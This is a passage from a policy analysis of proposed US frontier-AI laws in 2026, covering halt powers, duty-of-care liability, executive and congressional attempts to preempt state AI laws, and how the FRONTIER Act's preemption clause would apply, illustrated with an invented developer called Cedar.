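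The American AI Security Act comes closer to prior approval. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations. Cedar would give the agency its test results and launch plans, and the agency would presumably tell it to fix the classifier first. The fix would take eight weeks and delay the launch by about as long. But if the agency missed its deadline, Cedar could launch anyway. This protects developers from slow reviews, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the agency was short of staff.

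Other Democrats would go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to have a public charter and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) would bar anyone from training an advanced model until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains. Until then, Cedar would have no finished model to write a card about. The bill's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual one.

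### A duty of care

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on Senate aides and other people close to the talks. The September draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how strong that power should be or who should test the models, and they had not published any text.

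A duty of care usually works through negligence law, in which a company pays for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Courts often explain this with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In its modern form, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

C < r × L

where C is the cost of the precaution, r is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the loss if the harm occurs.

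Suppose an eight-week delay would cost Cedar $500 million, and the attack it might prevent would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $100 billion. Launching without the delay is negligent if waiting would have reduced the probability of the attack by more than 1 in 200. Experts could argue for years about whether it would have. But if Cedar could block biology questions in other languages for eight weeks at a cost of $5 million, failing to do so is negligent if the block would have reduced the probability by more than 1 in 20,000. Liability therefore works best for cheap precautions, because the case for them doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk.

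Cedar's card would greatly help the victims' lawyers because it proves that Cedar knew about the danger and launched anyway. They would still have to show that the attacker used Cedar's model and that its help made a difference. Even if they won, Cedar earns about $10 billion a year and could not pay $100 billion in damages, so it has too little reason to worry about the largest disasters. A regulator could solve this problem by enforcing a duty of care before anyone was hurt, but someone would have to decide what reasonable care requires.

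Liability can also be combined with the other designs. Under Amodei's plan, a company that followed the safety rules would still be liable under existing law for harm it caused. That seems right, because a developer often knows about dangers the rules miss.

### Should anyone be able to stop a model?

The argument for a power to halt models is that a warning does little good if nobody can act on it. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical, the government had no settled legal process for objecting. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, doubts that the risks will be addressed without measures that change companies' incentives. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for a power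 to halt catastrophically risky models.

A power to order developers to stop is least needed for the companies most willing to stop themselves. Developers can reply that they already do so, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a voluntary system cannot stop a developer that continues despite alarming findings in its own card.

Opponents worry more about who would hold the power. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei's plan has pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials with the kill switch. He also thinks that rules only large laboratories can afford would protect them from competition. This second criticism is fair for expensive approval systems but weak for emergency orders, which cost a developer nothing until it receives one.

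The worry that officials could abuse section 8 is well founded. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) connects the dispute to the company's questions about how the military was using its AI. The president can dismiss a Secretary of Commerce, who could use section 8 against a company the president disliked. But Anthropic's models went offline in June without section 8. The government evidently already has ways to stop a model, and a statute requiring written findings, deadlines and court review would make them harder to abuse, provided that judges can also review provisional orders.

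The main drawback of prior approval is that it delays every model, including the safe ones. If Cedar's model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, a 60-day review costs society about $3.3 billion. Drug regulators accept similar delays, but they can ask for trials with a known standard of proof. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that AI testers still can't say when they have tested enough to call a system safe. Without such a standard, an agency might approve every model, or reject every model after one bad accident.

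Stop orders are less burdensome than approval requirements because they delay only models that look dangerous, but they work only if the developer can still withdraw the model. This suggests requiring approval before developers release the weights of models that have passed a danger threshold, and relying on stop orders for models that developers run on their own servers.

A power to stop models could also make the documents worse. If a frank system card can lead to a 45-day suspension, Cedar's lawyers will want a vaguer card, and its managers may prefer not to run the tests most likely to produce alarming results. Fixed reporting requirements and outside assessors would reduce this problem. Requiring the Secretary to give credit for prompt disclosure would also help. For example, a developer that reported a weakness itself could be allowed to keep selling the model under a narrow restriction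 while it finished the fix.

Underuse of the Secretary's power under Section 8 may be a bigger danger than misuse. By the time officials understand a card like Cedar's, millions of people may depend on the model, and few politicians would want to turn it off to prevent a harm that might not happen. Section 8 lets the Secretary act but never requires it. Congress could at least require the Secretary to publish a decision within about two weeks whenever a developer reports that a model has passed a weapons threshold without complete safeguards.

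## Attempts to override state law without a federal standard

Audits, IVOs and emergency orders all depend on a statute that Congress hasn't passed. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal duties.

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it. If Congress barred states from requiring safety frameworks and California's attorney general then sued Cedar for breaking SB 53's framework rules, the judge would have to dismiss the case. An executive order with the same wording would not stop the lawsuit, because an executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only within powers Congress has given it.

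A president acting alone can sue states, withhold some grants and lobby legislators. But judges decide the lawsuits, and grant conditions must fit the statute that provides the money. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that an executive order had "blocked" states from passing AI laws.

### Two failures in Congress

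On 13 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of that year's budget bill. According to DLA Piper, it would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with limited exceptions. States could still have passed such laws, but according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce. Under the moratorium, California could have enacted SB 53 that September but could not have fined anyone under it until July 2035.

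The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up its share. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the amount at stake at $500 million. Senate rules largely confine bills like this one to budget matters, which is probably why the Senate added the condition.

Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated over a five-year version of the moratorium. After those talks failed, Blackburn joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey on an amendment to remove it, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium (Insurance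 Journal, 2025).

The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz had fought for a moratorium, yet he must have voted to remove it, since Tillis cast the only vote against removal. Other supporters probably also switched once they knew they had lost. Still, almost nobody in the Republican-controlled Senate wanted to go on record for a moratorium without federal rules.

Supporters tried again that November through the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it can carry provisions that would fail alone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, hoping to prevent regulation in New York and California.

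In a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), House members argued that Congress should not freeze state safeguards, "least of all when there are no meaningful federal protections in place". The California Attorney General asked that any federal law set a minimum that states could exceed. Several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

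### Executive Order 14365

Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, reproduced in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he acknowledges that a national standard requires Congress and tells agencies to act against the most "onerous" state laws until that standard exists.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
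| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | List onerous state AI laws, including any that the task force should challenge | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with onerous laws ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days |
| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on other grants | None |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
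| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that alter models' "truthful outputs" | 90 days |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemptive federal law to Congress | None |

Two of these tasks directly concern safety documents. Commerce's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI is making this argument against California's AB 2013. Of the agencies given tasks, only the FCC might replace state disclosure duties with federal ones. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and it's doubtful that those powers extend to what AI developers must publish about risks such as nerve agents.

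The funding threat is also limited. It covers only "non-deployment" funds, roughly what remains after a state has paid to build its networks, and applies only as far as federal law allows. A state could argue in court that Congress provided the money for internet access and attached no conditions about AI. However, a governor who needs the money might drop an AI bill rather than spend two years in court.

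### The White House against a Republican's bill

The administration's first known direct intervention in a Republican-led legislature, according to PPC Land (2026), concerned a bill much like SB 53. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties applied to developers earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to:

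- write, publish and follow a public safety plan;
- do the same with a child protection plan, if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments;
- report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office within 15 days.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would also have prohibited developers from making materially false statements. Employees who faced retaliation for reporting a violation could have sued for reinstatement and damages, and fines could have reached $1 million.

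A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gives no reason. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate, but legislative trackers suggest that it never got that far. BillTrack50 (2026) records that on 6 March the House filed it among bills not passed, and the Better Utah Institute lists no Senate stage.

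The order's child safety exemption covers only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. It doesn't restrict the task force or stop the White House from lobbying against a bill. Mintz (2026) noted that the intervention surprised people who thought the president had exempted child safety from his entire campaign against state laws.

On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure (Mintz, *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they offered to work with federal officials on consistency but concluded that the administration wanted more than coordination. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has also argued that states should protect children from AI's harms (Cabrera, *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations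 advance*, 2026). In June, Fiefia, who had defied the White House on AI, beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many factors decide primaries.

### A framework without duties for developers

On 20 March 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress. They cover seven areas, including child protection, free speech and preemption, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The recommendations are not legally binding, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and have led to no statute. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged at the time that the White House was setting out a position rather than advancing a bill.

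The framework recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security explains that this phrase comes from court decisions on interstate commerce and has no established meaning in federal preemption law. In those decisions, judges strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A judge applying this test to SB 53 would have to weigh the burden of writing safety frameworks against a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, and two judges could easily reach opposite answers.

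A clearer and broader recommendation, quoted by PBS, is that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The framework also says states shouldn't penalize developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. States would still have a say in where data centers go and how their own agencies buy AI. But the framework doesn't address catastrophic dangers such as out-of-control AI agents. If Congress had adopted the framework as written, it might well have overridden SB 53 without creating a federal duty to publish a safety framework.

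### Colorado's law and the FTC's theory

On 9 January, the Justice Department announced the task force that Trump had ordered. Its first case was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", such as hiring software that disadvantages applicants of one race. The act also required developers and users of such systems to disclose certain information. Legislators had already postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026.

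On 9 April, xAI sued to block the act. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) lists four grounds: free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment by making companies guard against unintentional differences between groups while excusing discrimination meant to promote diversity. The government could have made this constitutional claim without an executive order.

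Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly asked to pause the case, so the order did not decide who was right. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, before any ruling. The new act relies mainly on notices to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislators, but the earlier postponement suggests that they already had doubts.

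The FTC issued its proposal on 1 July, more than three months after the order's deadline. The FTC would apply section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on deceiving consumers, to a company that steers its model toward undisclosed goals, such as an ideological agenda, instead of what users asked for (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC (2026) contends that Colorado's act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological reasons, and that federal law "impliedly" preempts such an act wherever the two conflict. Implied preemption means that a federal statute displaces a state law without an explicit provision to that effect, for example because nobody could obey both.

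The FTC's own proposal undermines this argument. Reed Smith (2026) reports that, under the proposal, a company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing, clearly and repeatedly, that its system puts other objectives first. A company that follows Colorado's law could therefore also comply with section 5 by making this disclosure. The FTC Act has no clause that expressly preempts state law, and states have enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside it for decades.

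It is unclear which Colorado law the FTC had in mind. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the target as already repealed, while PPC Land (2026) reports that the proposal targets the revised act. It is hard to see how a law based on notices would force a model to give false answers. The same is true of SB 53, because publishing a framework does not change a model's output. Even if the FTC won this argument, most state duties to publish safety documents would remain in force.

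EPIC (2026) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, both asked the FTC to abandon the statement. EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not preempted, and that it would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still described the statement as proposed. The article also treated it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acts.

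By then, the Justice Department had merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Besides challenging state laws, the new body deals with foreign spies, criminal organizations and fraud.

### How good is the administration's case?

The administration argues that AI crosses state lines, that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, and that delay would set the United States back in its competition with China and other rivals.

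Interstate commerce is a good reason for Congress to legislate, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate it, but it is a weaker reason for courts to strike down state laws when Congress has not acted. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, a state can probably set some conditions on chatbots developed in other states.

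The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But few of them concern frontier models, and the three state laws that require safety frameworks use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The president's concern for start-ups applies much less to these three laws than to a broad law like Colorado's original act, because their heavier duties fall only on large developers.

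The argument about China depends on how much a state law slows developers down. An American company could lose its lead if it had to wait a long time for approval before each release, but publishing a safety framework it has already written takes almost no time.

Opponents are largely right that the president and the FTC lack the authority to override these state laws. Congress could grant that authority, but their other objection, that the administration has offered little in exchange, would still stand. Without SB 53, safety frameworks would again be voluntary, and developers could drop them at any time.

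### Few votes for preemption alone

Developers and the White House want preemption, but a Republican Congress declined twice in 2025 to grant it without federal duties. The first proposal would have frozen state rules on nearly all AI for ten years, including rules on deepfakes and robocalls that many Republicans like. A shorter freeze limited to frontier models, such as the three-year one in the Great American AI Act draft, might attract more votes.

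Adding federal duties would not satisfy everyone either. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to require safety testing and public findings on incidents, and to prohibit preemption of state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Preemption would take power from their offices, so they have an interest in opposing it, but members of Congress from their states will hear from them.

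Pressure from the White House has worked best where its own party governs. Utah's Republican legislature let HB 286 die, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Executive Order 14365, and Illinois enacted a stricter law the following July. The Utah bill's failure did very little for large developers, which operate nationwide and still have to comply with California's law. To escape that law, they need a federal statute, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Some of those votes would have to come from Democrats, who can demand federal requirements for developers in return.

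## Ceiling, floor and moratorium: what each preemption clause would do

Any bill that trades federal duties for preemption has to define which state laws it displaces, and small differences in wording have large effects. One clause proposed in 2026 would suspend much of state AI law, while another would leave the strictest state laws in force.

Federal law displaces state law in three ways. In express preemption, Congress describes the state laws it is displacing, as section 9 of the FRONTIER Act does. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that judges infer it left states no room, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 for radiation safety at nuclear power plants. In conflict preemption, federal law displaces a state law that makes it impossible to obey the federal one or that obstructs the federal law's purpose. For example, federal law would displace a state requirement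 that Cedar, the invented very large developer, publish a file that federal law required it to keep secret.

Congress can also choose how much to leave to the states. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

- **Ceiling preemption:** no state may demand a report within 24 hours.
- **Floor preemption:** a state may demand a report within 24 hours, but a 15-day deadline gives way to the federal one.
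- **Moratorium:** no state may enforce any deadline until 2030, whether or not a federal one exists.
- **Savings clause:** the law leaves alone any state deadline for incidents that harm children.

The scope of a clause (which subjects it covers) and its strength (whether states may go further) are separate choices. A ceiling on incident deadlines alone, for example, would leave states free to regulate hiring software as they liked. People often object to one while calling it the other. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the June draft's strength, complaining that it turns a floor into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects mainly to its scope. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which states lose only the powers over catastrophic risk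 that Congress replaces with strong federal duties.

### The four proposals

| Proposal | Scope | Strength | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Moratorium, with federal duties | Three years unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing, incident reporting | Ceiling | Permanent |
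| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reporting | Ceiling | No expiry reported |
| Trahan's summary, November 2026 | Apparently the same subjects as section 9 | Floor | No full text yet |

The June draft has by far the widest scope. It defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It leaves laws of general applicability in place. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it also preserves state authority over activities at or after deployment.

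According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI. But it is probably broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which preempts a state law only if that law names the subject reserved for federal regulation. Bullock expects judges to consider what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption of a rule about training by rewriting it as a ban on selling models trained in ways the rule prohibits.

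Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly displace AB 2013, Colorado's new AI law and a Texas law whose provisions include a ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would reach AB 2013 and parts of California's law on watermarking AI content, and that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override the frontier laws, but this is hard to reconcile with either the draft's text or the account from Trahan's office.

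Anthropic's draft covers much the same ground as section 9. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incidents. In June, Anthropic (2026) had argued in its *Advanced AI Framework* that Congress should preempt state law only after enacting a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only on the functions Congress has expressly taken over.

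It is debatable whether Anthropic's draft meets that condition. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that it could prevent stronger rules later. The clause may change because, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it.

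Under Trahan's summary of 19 November, section 9 would become a floor. State laws more protective than the bill would remain in force and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### What section 9 covers

Section 9 is the last section of the FRONTIER Act, directly after the emergency powers. In the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, it bars states and their cities and counties from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

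- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, how its models did on tests for that risk, or other facts about a model that bear on it;
- outside audits or assessments of a developer's work on catastrophic risk, including any certification or approval that a state requires before release;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

A savings clause protects four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for the state's own use of AI.

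The list of preempted areas does not include safeguards, so a state apparently could require Cedar to have safeguards even though it could not require Cedar to describe them. For example, a state might prohibit the release of any model past a bioweapons threshold unless its classifier worked in every major language. Because that rule requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, Cedar would have to argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme. The sponsors may have intended this, since their summary describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions the Act occupies. But it would disappoint developers who hoped section 9 would give them a single national rulebook, because a rule about safeguards could cost them far more than another report.

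In another respect, section 9 is too broad. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but the bar on state law protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. Alder, the invented company that earned too little to count as large, would have no federal duty to publish a framework, and no state could impose one. The same would be true of a developer whose dangerous model fell below the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary cannot lower. A developer can gain the protection without taking on the duties, so this is not one-to-one preemption. Congress could fix this by limiting the bar to developers that have the corresponding federal duty.

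Section 9 has no expiry date or delayed start, so its ban on state rules would begin on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and section 9 displaced SB 53's framework duty, there might be no American law requiring a framework until July 2028. The first IVO reports might not arrive until the end of 2029. Khan warned of such a gap when she reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. To avoid it, each part of the ban should start only when the corresponding federal duty does.

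### Does "new" spare the laws already in force?

Congress is unlikely to pass anything before the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all take effect. Whether section 9 would displace them depends on how "new" is interpreted, because the bill does not define it.

The word "new" might refer to time, covering any obligation a state creates after the federal law. King seems to read it this way, since he writes that the bill preempts "new state rules". California, New York and Illinois would then keep their laws, but the other 47 states could not copy them, and California could not strengthen its own.

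"New" might instead refer to content, so that an obligation is new if federal law does not already impose it. California could then keep enforcing the duties that match the federal ones and would lose only those that go further, such as its requirement that frameworks cover safeguards as a separate topic.

Neither interpretation fits what the sponsors wrote in July. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. The clause would displace those laws completely only if "new" meant any duty that a state creates specifically for AI developers, as opposed to duties everyone already has. The clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which gives this interpretation some support, because the word "enforce" would be less necessary in a clause meant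 only for future laws.

A judge would probably give the text more weight than a summary from one sponsor's office, which is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole intended. California would therefore have a decent chance of keeping SB 53. But developers would also have a reasonable argument, and they might stop complying while the courts decided.

Illinois' audits would be harder to classify because the state passed the law in 2026, but the audits do not begin until January 2028. If Congress acted in July 2027, the state law would predate the federal one, but the audit requirement would not have started. New York has a similar problem because its financial-services office could write rules under the RAISE Act after the federal law passed. The drafters could settle both cases by giving a cutoff date or listing the statutes they want to displace.

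### Six hard cases

The table assumes that Trahan's floor keeps section 9's subjects and exceptions. Anthropic's draft would probably give much the same results as section 9, since it reportedly covers the same three subjects.

| State measure | June draft | Section 9 | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a framework | Probably suspended | Publication displaced unless "new" spares it; the duty to follow might survive | Survives where stricter than the federal duty |
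| Illinois' yearly audits | Probably suspended | Displaced unless "new" spares them | Survive where stricter than federal audits |
| AB 2013's training-data summaries | Suspended | Survive | Survive |
| A child-protection plan like Utah's | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |
| A rule that a doctor must check every AI reading of a scan | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A negligence suit that cites a system card | Survives | Survives | Survives |

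SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks might survive section 9, because following a framework, unlike publishing one, is not disclosure. California could argue that it may still punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, even if it can't require them to publish one. The sponsors probably didn't intend this result, but it would be useful because California could then enforce any framework a developer published to comply with federal law.

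AB 2013 shows how much narrower section 9 is than the June draft. Section 9 covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so it would not cover the summary AB 2013 requires, which tells an author whether a company trained on her novels.

Child-protection plans are the least certain case under the June draft. DLA Piper expects laws on companion chatbots to be unaffected, because the draft does not cover what happens after deployment. Bullock is less sure, since a developer may be able to comply with some of those laws, such as Idaho's, only by changing how it trains the model. Section 9 avoids this problem by expressly protecting laws about harm to minors. If Utah had passed HB 286, the bill's requirement for child-protection plans would survive section 9, but its requirement that developers publish public safety plans would not, unless the word "new" exempted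 it.

The hospital rule survives every version because it regulates how a doctor uses AI, but adding a reporting requirement would make it vulnerable to section 9. Suppose the state required hospitals to report dangerous AI errors to its health department, and one hospital had trained its own model. That hospital would count as a developer, and section 9's third area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. The hospital could argue that it need not report a missed tumor. A rule requiring reports of all serious medical errors would survive, since it does not target AI developers. This part of section 9 has "frontier AI" in its heading, so the drafters probably did not have hospitals in mind, and adding the word "catastrophic" would exclude errors like the missed tumor.

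In the negligence case, suppose the victims of an attack sue Cedar and cite the system card in which it admitted that its classifier often failed in other languages. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the savings clause protects the suit, and section 9 does not stop a jury from seeing the card. Cedar would have its best chance of defeating a claim that it should have published a clearer warning, because such a claim resembles a state disclosure duty.

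Cedar might also argue that it was careful because it did everything the federal law required. Section 9 does not settle how much weight that argument deserves. Anthropic proposed in June that compliance with federal rules should not by itself create immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. Congress could add a sentence to that effect.

### Who decides which law is "more protective"?

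Suppose a state requires two compliance audits a year but gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act requires one audit and allows 72 hours. The state law is stricter on audits but looser on incident reporting, so it is unclear whether a floor that preserves "more protective" laws would preserve it.

A judge who had to accept or reject the whole law could save its audits only by keeping its weak deadline. It makes more sense to compare one duty at a time, in which case the second audit would survive and the 15-day deadline would be preempted.

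Some state duties can't be ranked as stricter or weaker than the federal ones. A state might require developers to publish biology test results that the federal law lets them redact. Researchers would learn more from the full results, but attackers might too. Another state might set its computing power threshold at a tenth of the federal one but impose fewer duties, which would cover more companies less thoroughly.

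Unless Congress chose someone else, judges would decide these questions after a developer sued a state or raised preemption as a defense. They could take years and disagree with one another. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could decide faster, but states would have good reason to distrust an official of an administration that called Utah's bill "unfixable" without explaining why. The safer choice is to leave the decision to judges, have them compare the state and federal duties one by one, and make the developer prove that the state's duty is weaker.

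Congress could also avoid most of the problem by dropping the comparison between state and federal rules. Weaker state laws can usually stay in force without harm, because a developer that meets a federal 72-hour reporting deadline also meets a state's 15-day one. Ordinary conflict preemption would still displace state rules that made it impossible to obey the federal ones. A floor's main benefit is removing weaker duplicates, which may not be worth years of litigation over the meaning of "protective".

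### Would a floor leave fifty rulebooks?

The industry's main objection to a floor is that it would not create a national standard. If every state may go further, a developer still has to follow 50 legislatures, and the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the rest of the country. The objection is fair on democratic grounds as well as on cost, since people in Ohio do not vote for California's legislators.

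The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so even if it were right, it would be almost no help in estimating the cost of an extra audit or incident report at a handful of frontier developers.

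King makes a better case for a ceiling, arguing that Congress should set a single rule where state laws would require duplicate reports or contradict one another, because contradictions could force a company to make different products for different states. Contradictions are less likely with documents than with products, since Cedar can write one framework that satisfies the strictest state and publish it everywhere. Duplication is a more realistic worry, because if 20 states each required their own auditor, Cedar's safety staff could spend much of the year answering the same questions.

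So far, states have not done this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The three frontier laws are largely similar, with some local differences, but a floor would not guarantee that they stay that way.

Defenders of a floor reply that states must be able to respond when Congress does not. Carson told Roll Call that state lawmakers have been a backstop for tech accountability over the past two decades while Congress stalled. The Hugging Face attack, for example, showed that SB 53's injury condition leaves a serious gap, which California's legislature could close in its next session. If a future incident revealed a similar gap in the federal definition of a safety incident, a ceiling would prevent every state from closing it, and the public would have to wait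 for Congress.

For these three subjects, the defenders seem to have the better argument. A floor would probably mean extra paperwork for some of the richest companies in the world, while a ceiling could leave a dangerous gap that no state may fill. The industry's concern about duplication deserves an answer, but Congress could address much of it without a general ceiling by setting one national form for incident reports and requiring states to accept a federal audit for everything it covers. A state could then ask Cedar about matters outside the audit, but could not make it repeat the whole audit.

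### A ceiling that expires

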